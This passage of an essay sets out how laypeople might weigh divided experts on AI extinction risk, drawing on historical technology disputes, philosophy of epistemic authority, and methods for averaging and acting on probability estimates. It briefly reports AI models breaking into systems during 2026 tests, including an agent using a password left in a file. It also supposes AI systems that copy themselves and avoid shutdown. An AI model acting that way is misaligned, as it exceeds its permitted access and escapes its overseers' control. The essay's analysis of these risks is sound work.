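| Dispute | Who warned | Who reassured | Who stood to gain | What people found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaded petrol** | Patterson and some public health scientists | Kehoe, with industry money | Makers of petrol and lead | The warning was right |
| **Nuclear reactors** | Outside critics and a few engineers | The commission and the industry | The commission and the industry | The stated certainty was unjustified, though the study had found real weak points |
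| **Space shuttle** | Working engineers | NASA's managers | Managers who needed funding and launches | The engineers were about right |
| **Recombinant DNA** | The researchers, then outside critics | Most of the same researchers | Researchers and, later, biotechnology firms | The experiments were much safer than feared |
| **Particle colliders** | Outsiders and a few physicists | Most particle physicists | Physicists whose projects were at risk | No harm, though the first safety papers had errors |

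Among the features a layperson might look for, independent measurement has the best record. Patterson measured lead, Ullian counted failed rockets, NIH scientists tested whether they could infect mice, and astronomers observed white dwarfs. Their findings all supported the side that turned out to be right. Nobody could measure how often reactors melted down, and even a balanced panel of experts could not decide whether the official figure was too high or too low.

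It also helped if outsiders could check how the supposed danger worked. At a televised hearing, Feynman put a piece of O-ring rubber in iced water and showed that it did not spring back when cold. Any viewer could follow this. The physicists' case about cosmic rays was much harder to follow, but they published it, and unfriendly readers found mistakes that others then corrected. Kehoe's critics could not repeat his research without money and laboratories of their own.

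Whether people had a stake in the technology was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Kehoe and NASA's managers had an interest in saying it was safe, and they were wrong, but collider physicists and biologists had similar interests and their reassurances have held up. A layperson who had trusted only disinterested people would have opposed the LHC and probably insulin made by bacteria.

Working directly with a technology helped people notice that something was going wrong. Engineers saw the eroded seals and the sticking valve before any outsider did. That experience was less useful for judging what counted as normal. Kehoe knew more than Patterson about workers who handled lead, but he didn't see that everyone else was contaminated too.

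### Why five cases cannot give a rate

These five disputes are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often builders or outsiders are right. People remember the disputes that ended in disaster and forget most of the false alarms. Few people have heard of the "bosenova", for example. Johnson writes that a science blogger suggested the LHC's liquid helium coolant might explode like a small star and destroy part of Switzerland and France. Two CERN physicists explained why it could not.

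Forgetting like this can greatly distort how often outsiders appear to have been right. Suppose outsiders raised the alarm in 100 disputes and were right in 10. If historians write about eight of those 10 but only nine of the 90 false alarms, a reader will find that outsiders were right in eight cases out of 17, or 47 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

Disputes can also be missing from the historical record because a warning worked. If the managers had listened to their engineers and waited for warmer weather, Challenger would probably have flown safely that week, and hardly anyone would now cite the engineers as having been right.

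A run of successes does not prove that a risk was small. The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger was lost. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes was 79 per cent, so those flights were almost no evidence against the engineers who put the risk that high. Millions of harmless DNA experiments are much stronger evidence of low risk, because even a small risk per experiment would probably have caused harm by now. They are weaker evidence about new kinds of experiment.

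A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety when a failure would cause extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Ord and colleagues explain that the Brookhaven safety case didn't account for this, and that Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed the omission in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Bostrom and Tegmark corrected for it by considering when Earth formed. If natural collisions kept destroying planets, most surviving observers should live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was still safe despite the flaw in its safety case.

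### How far AI resembles each case

With AI, as with the colliders, the worst feared outcome is human extinction, and in both disputes most of the people able to judge the technology also want to work on it. Physicists, however, could cite old stars that had survived cosmic-ray collisions as evidence that colliders were safe. AI researchers have no comparable evidence from nature about superintelligence, and they also lack a settled theory from which to calculate the risk.

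The formula that Ord and colleagues used still applies to people who are very sure that AI is safe. If a reader thinks Gary Marcus's case against extinction is 90 per cent likely to be sound, and that the risk is 5 per cent if it isn't, their overall estimate should be at least 0.5 per cent. This holds even if a sound case would rule out extinction entirely. For the same reason, someone who thinks extinction is almost certain should lower their estimate to allow for mistakes. The correction hardly changes Evan Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent, which already leaves plenty of room for error.

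Like Berg and his colleagues in recombinant DNA research, the AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warned about their own work. The outcome of the DNA dispute is a reason not to treat insiders' alarm as proof. But the biologists paused their experiments and then tested the feared dangers on mice. They also depended on public money, which the NIH could withhold from anyone who broke the rules. AI companies have private money and powerful rivals, and no one has a comparably safe way to test a superintelligence.

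As with AI risk, experts in the reactor dispute had to estimate the chance of something that had never happened. Rasmussen's team had records of how often pumps and valves failed. People who multiply the chances of superintelligence, loss of control and extinction have no such records, so their margins of error should be wider than his. Dividing the risk into steps may still help them find the ones that most need work, as it did for Rasmussen.

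The break-ins by AI models during tests in 2026 resemble what happened at NASA. The damage was limited, like the early O-ring erosion, and a company could mistake that for a margin of safety. But the models were not supposed to break into anything, so small damage so far is poor evidence about what a more capable model would do. The division by rank may be reversed at AI companies, however, if Samuel Marks is right about Anthropic's senior staff.

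The lead industry paid for most of the research on leaded petrol, much as AI companies hold most of the records of what their unreleased models do. If Jacob Coxon is right that AI executives are more frightened in private than in public, Kehoe's letters about lead paint are a precedent for that too. But the lead industry had no equivalent of Hubinger's public warnings, and lead was already in people's blood, where an outsider with a clean enough laboratory could measure it without the industry's permission.

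## What should people believe and decide when the experts stay divided?

Governments had to decide about leaded petrol, reactors and colliders long before anyone could show which experts were right, and they are in the same position with AI. A layperson may trust one side somewhat more but be unable to dismiss the other. They must then decide what to believe and what to support, and deciding what to support is sometimes easier.

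### Should an expert's judgement replace one's own?

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate political authority's instruction takes the place of a person's own reasons, which he called preemption. Drivers who accept the law's authority stop at a red light without weighing the law against their hurry to get home. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* applies the idea to belief. She holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons" for or against it. The person still remembers those reasons but gives them no weight.

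The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a rash correctly nine times in ten and the patient gets it right six times in ten. If there are only two possible diagnoses and their mistakes are independent, the doctor is right in six of every seven disagreements. A patient who overrules the doctor will therefore usually be wrong, and would do better always to defer.

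Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. People tend to guess green about 75 per cent of the time, which makes them right on about 62.5 per cent of flashes. Rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time.

Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes these experiments and argues that people should still not behave like the rats. If a trusted pastor says that women are morally inferior to men, churchgoers who have set aside everything else they know about women have no grounds for rejecting the claim. Zagzebski accepts that an outrageous claim can end someone's trust in an authority, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Lackey replies that a patient can recognise the advice as outrageous only by comparing it with other things they know, which preemption forbids.

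Lackey also thinks the track-record argument supports a different rule, to follow the authority unless one is certain that it is wrong. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel repeats the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's answer that laypeople are often certain and mistaken. They may even be certain that an expert is wrong because they know so little about the subject.

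Lackey would treat experts as advisers. Courts have jurors weigh an expert witness's testimony with the other evidence, because there would be little need for jurors if the expert's opinion replaced that evidence. Jurors may still give the testimony so much weight that it settles the matter.

An adviser also has to be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines an oncologist who hasn't seen a patient's scans but tells him he has pancreatic cancer because a good colleague told her so. She may know the diagnosis is true, but she can't explain it or respond if the patient doubts it. A computer scientist who repeats a colleague's estimate of a 10 per cent risk of extinction without knowing how the colleague reached it is in much the same position.

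### When two experts contradict each other

Goldman notes that a listener may have some reason to believe each of two speakers, but cannot be entitled to believe both if their claims are incompatible. This raises a difficulty for preemption, the view that an expert's word replaces the listener's other reasons. Lackey argues that if those reasons are replaced, the listener has nothing left with which to choose between the experts.

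Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that people can resolve a conflict between experts only by working out which party they trust most after careful reflection. She is wary of splitting the difference. But admirers of Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander could each follow her advice and still trust the person they already admired, as Neil Levy would predict. She also accepts that degrees of authority matter when authorities compete, which brings her closer to Lackey's weighing approach.

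Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends a more limited version. He argues that an expert has normally considered the layperson's evidence already, so a layperson who adds it to the expert's verdict is probably counting it twice. This holds only if the layperson has no reason to think that

- they have relevant evidence the expert lacks
- the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field
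- the same evidence allows several equally rational answers.

On extinction from AI, the second condition fails because every expert has to rely on something outside their own field. The third is also doubtful, because researchers with similar training and the same data reach very different estimates. Grundmann adds that when the evidence of someone's expertise is weak, their judgment should only partly replace a layperson's own reasons. So even on his view, a layperson has little reason to adopt Evan Hubinger's estimate or Gary Marcus's dismissal outright.

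Lackey's view is better suited to divided experts, since juries routinely hear experts who contradict each other. It is less helpful for deciding how much weight to give each one. She suggests noticing who explains the issues clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. These are signs of a good teacher, but Levy's hired debater could show all of them and still be wrong.

The philosopher Michael Huemer advises laypeople to suspend judgement when experts are widely divided. He argues that if the people who know most have not worked out the answer, a layperson who claims to have done so is being arrogant. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, finds this argument powerful, and also warns against choosing the experts who hold the view one already liked. This is good advice for anyone who feels certain that AI will kill everyone or that it won't.

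Governments, however, can't avoid deciding. If they do nothing because experts disagree, they are acting as if the risk were too small to matter, while banning AI research would mean treating it as large. They need at least a rough estimate of the risk to make either choice.

Laypeople can defer more fully on narrower questions. Worsnip thinks the case for setting aside one's own judgement is strongest when nearly all the experts agree. Specialists come much closer to such agreement on alignment than on extinction, so even a reader who finds their chatbot polite and helpful should believe them when they say alignment is unsolved.

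### Two ways to average the estimates

In the XPT, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. A layperson who trusts both groups equally could take the arithmetic mean, which is 1.69 per cent.

The other common method is the geometric mean of the odds. It converts each probability into odds, multiplies the two, and takes the square root:

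$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03}{0.97} \times \frac{0.0038}{0.9962}} \approx 0.0109$$

Odds of 0.0109 to 1 equal a probability of about 1.07 per cent. The second row of the table shows the same calculation for the final medians in the study of 22 people who disagreed about AI.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.38% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 20% and 0.12% | about 10% | 1.7% |

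The choice of method changes the first answer by a factor of about 1.6 and the second by about 6. The arithmetic mean of a large number and a tiny one is about half the large one, however tiny the other is. The geometric mean falls whenever either estimate does. For small risks, if one estimate is k times the other, the arithmetic mean is larger than the geometric by a factor of about

$$\frac{k+1}{2\sqrt{k}}$$

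The averages differ by a factor of 5 when the estimates differ by a factor of 100, and by a factor of 50 when the estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean over averaging log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one expert is roughly right and the other adds nothing, but can't tell which is which. That person would give the 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent estimates equal chances of being right, which makes the overall risk 1.69 per cent.

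The geometric method can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100 per cent. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and each of three pundits gives a different candidate 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. The geometric method gives each candidate about 32.5 per cent, which totals less than 100. The arithmetic mean gives each candidate a third.

The geometric mean suits experts who have each considered everything carefully, because an extreme estimate from such a person probably reflects strong evidence. One reader of the essay simulated experts who watched the same evidence build up but stopped at different times. Those with extreme forecasts had usually watched for longer, so the geometric mean was more accurate. Other readers say it has also done better on real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

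A single bad estimate can mislead either method. In one reader's example, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. The geometric mean is more easily distorted by an estimate that is far too low. If the superforecasters had said one in a billion instead of 0.38 per cent, the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.07 per cent to about 1 in 180,000, while the arithmetic mean would still have been 1.5 per cent.

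The right estimate sometimes lies outside the range of the experts' estimates. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a coin whose bias could be anything, with every possibility equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds. That is correct if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the chance is three quarters. Researchers have improved real forecasts by averaging them and then moving the result towards 0 or 100 per cent to allow for separate evidence.

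People who estimate AI risk share most of their evidence, so the public has little reason to go outside the range of their estimates. Within that range, the arithmetic mean seems the better default, because the two sides start from very different pictures of the world, one of which is probably much closer to the truth. The geometric mean did well on Metaculus for questions whose answers people could check, but that doesn't show that a very low estimate of extinction risk reflects strong evidence. With either method, people who merely copy a leader should not count as extra experts. Calculating both averages is worthwhile because they often lead to the same decision.

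### Decisions that do not depend on who is right

Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI, and its cost is 0.05 per cent as bad as extinction itself. The measure is worth taking if its benefit exceeds its cost:

$$\text{risk} \times \text{share of the risk removed} > \text{cost as a share of the loss}$$

The measure is justified here only if the risk exceeds 0.5 per cent, which is its cost of 0.05 per cent divided by a tenth. The AI experts in the XPT put the risk at 3 per cent and so should support the measure, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent and should oppose it. If the cost falls to 0.01 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent, and both groups should support the measure.

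The table compares three measures that would each remove a tenth of the risk. The study of 22 people covered a slightly wider set of catastrophes than extinction alone, but the calculation is the same.

| Estimate of the risk | Cost 0.01% (threshold 0.1%) | Cost 0.05% (threshold 0.5%) | Cost 0.5% (threshold 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **XPT superforecasters:** 0.38% | accept | reject | reject |
| **XPT AI experts:** 3% | accept | accept | reject |
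| **Either average of the two:** 1.07% or 1.69% | accept | accept | reject |
| **Sceptics in the study of 22:** 0.12% | accept | reject | reject |
| **Worried group in the study of 22:** 20% | accept | accept | accept |
| **Their geometric mean:** 1.7% | accept | accept | reject |
| **Their arithmetic mean:** about 10% | accept | accept | accept |

Every group should accept the cheapest measure, even though their estimates of the risk range from 0.12 to 20 per cent, so a layperson can support it without deciding which group is right. The choice of averaging method changes the decision only for the most expensive measure, and only when the disagreement is widest.

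These costs are shares of an enormous loss, so even a tiny share is a large sum. If each of the world's roughly 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, far less than American regulators have generally assumed, extinction would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. The cheapest measure in the table could then cost $800 billion. Prompt reporting of incidents and access for outside testers would cost far less. If the risk of extinction is 0.38 per cent, as the superforecasters estimated, a $10 billion programme would pay for itself if it removed one part in 3,000 of that risk.

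Many such measures also have benefits unrelated to extinction. Better security would help prevent break-ins like the one at the Australian Medicare site, which do harm even if Marcus is right about extinction.

### Objections to the calculation

Anyone can make a small risk look important by multiplying it by a vast loss. At $1 million a life, even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would justify spending $800 million to reduce it by a tenth. If a trillion future people also count, a one-in-a-billion risk would justify spending $100 million for the same reduction. In an extreme case that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and threatens astronomical harm if you refuse, and the calculation seems to justify handing it over.

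The objection is a good reason to ignore probabilities that nobody can estimate. No one can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk by intuition, and a critic could just as easily imagine a one-in-a-billion chance that the safety measure itself causes the disaster. But the objection is a weaker reason to ignore the XPT's estimates. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 1 in 260, and few people would board an aircraft with those odds of crashing.

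Precautions can also do harm. Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This mild version of the precautionary principle fits the calculation above because it considers cost. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until its supporters prove it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version forbids every option, including the precaution, because each carries some risk. A regulator who demands more tests of a new medicine may protect patients from side effects, but other patients may die while they wait for the medicine.

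The same could happen with AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year pause would lead to about 6 million more deaths, or 0.075 per cent of everyone alive. A pause that removed a tenth of the extinction risk would be worthwhile only if that risk were above 0.75 per cent. The XPT's experts should support such a pause and its superforecasters should oppose it.

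Experts dispute each number in that example. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases soon will estimate much more harm from a pause, while someone who expects little medical progress from AI will estimate almost none. The benefit is just as uncertain. If less careful developers overtook those who paused, the pause might remove only a hundredth of the risk, and the threshold would rise to 7.5 per cent. The pause might even increase the risk. A layperson should ask economists, doctors and people who study international agreements about these effects, as well as AI researchers.

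Opponents may still be able to agree on a pause that begins only if something alarming happens. If METR or a similar group found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, the sceptics in the study of 22 would raise their estimate of the risk to about 1 per cent, above the 0.75 per cent threshold. So they could agree now to a one-year pause after such a finding, while expecting that the pause would almost certainly never happen. The worried group would get less than it wanted, but more than by waiting for the sceptics to change their minds.

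### How much evidence is enough?

Even people who agree about the probability of harm can disagree about whether to call something safe. Suppose a company is about to release a model, and two testers both see a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous. The first thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as delaying a safe one, so she would delay if the chance of danger exceeds 1 per cent. The second thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad and would delay only if that chance exceeds 50 per cent. The first therefore reports that the model has not been shown to be safe, while the second reports that it is safe enough. The testers differ only in their values, though a reader might take this for a scientific dispute.

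In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that scientists who could foresee the harm from a mistake should consider it when they decide how much evidence is enough. One objection is that scientists could report probabilities and let politicians decide what to do. Douglas replied that scientists have to make judgements long before they have a probability to report. In one of her examples, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of liver tissue from rats given dioxin, a toxic chemical. A pathologist who counts more of the doubtful cases as tumours will raise more false alarms but miss fewer real dangers.

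People who review the records of AI agents face similar doubtful cases. If an agent uses a password that someone carelessly left in a file, a reviewer can record misbehaviour by the model or poor security by the staff. Anthropic shifted between explanations of this kind for its own models' break-ins within two months. The reviewers' choice affects the incident rate, which others treat as a fact.

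In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may affect how much evidence someone needs but may not serve as evidence. A tester may therefore demand stronger proof that a model is safe because a mistake would be terrible. But the tester must not conclude that the model is dangerous because they want the company regulated, or that it is safe because they own shares.

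When an expert calls a risk "low" or "unacceptable", a layperson can use this distinction by asking what probability the expert has in mind and how likely the harm would have to be before the expert changed the word. The first answer depends on expertise, but the second depends largely on how the expert compares the two possible mistakes, and the layperson may reasonably compare them differently.

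### Who decides how much risk others should bear?

A surgeon may know that an operation has a 2 per cent chance of killing the patient, but the patient decides whether to have it, because the patient is the one who might die and knows what another ten years of life would mean to them. Worsnip applies the same reasoning to public questions. An epidemiologist can estimate how a virus will spread but has no special expertise in weighing infections against loneliness or lost schooling. An economist may know which policy would raise national income the most, but that doesn't make them an authority on whether income matters more than equality.

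Some philosophers think that people can be experts on moral questions, and that others may sometimes defer to them. Even if that is right, the people who know the relevant facts need not be moral experts, since AI researchers are not chosen for their judgement about how much danger it is acceptable to impose on strangers.

AI researchers may also have different preferences from the people who share the risk. Suppose an engineer thinks advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 90 per cent chance of ending most disease. The engineer might accept that gamble for themselves, especially if they love the work and own shares in the company. But building the system imposes the same gamble on people who would refuse it and who, unlike patients offered a treatment, can't opt out. The engineer's 10 per cent estimate may deserve a lot of weight, but their willingness to take the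 risk deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

People therefore have to make this choice together. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) makes a similar point about the COVID-19 pandemic. Doctors knew far more than other citizens about slowing the virus, but they had no exclusive knowledge of how to weigh freedom against illness and death. He thinks the legitimacy of measures such as long school closures probably depended on the public being able to debate them, or at least push back.

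Voters can decide how much risk to accept, but their vote doesn't change how large the risk is. Voters need experts to tell them what an unreleased model can do and how a proposed safeguard might fail. The board of residents that reviewed Harvard's DNA research in 1976 relied on scientists in a similar way.

That board represented the city where the laboratory would stand, and its members would have been among the first harmed by an accident. But no electorate includes everyone an AI catastrophe could kill. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so if American voters accepted a 1 per cent risk of extinction, they would be accepting it for people in Kenya and Japan who had no vote.
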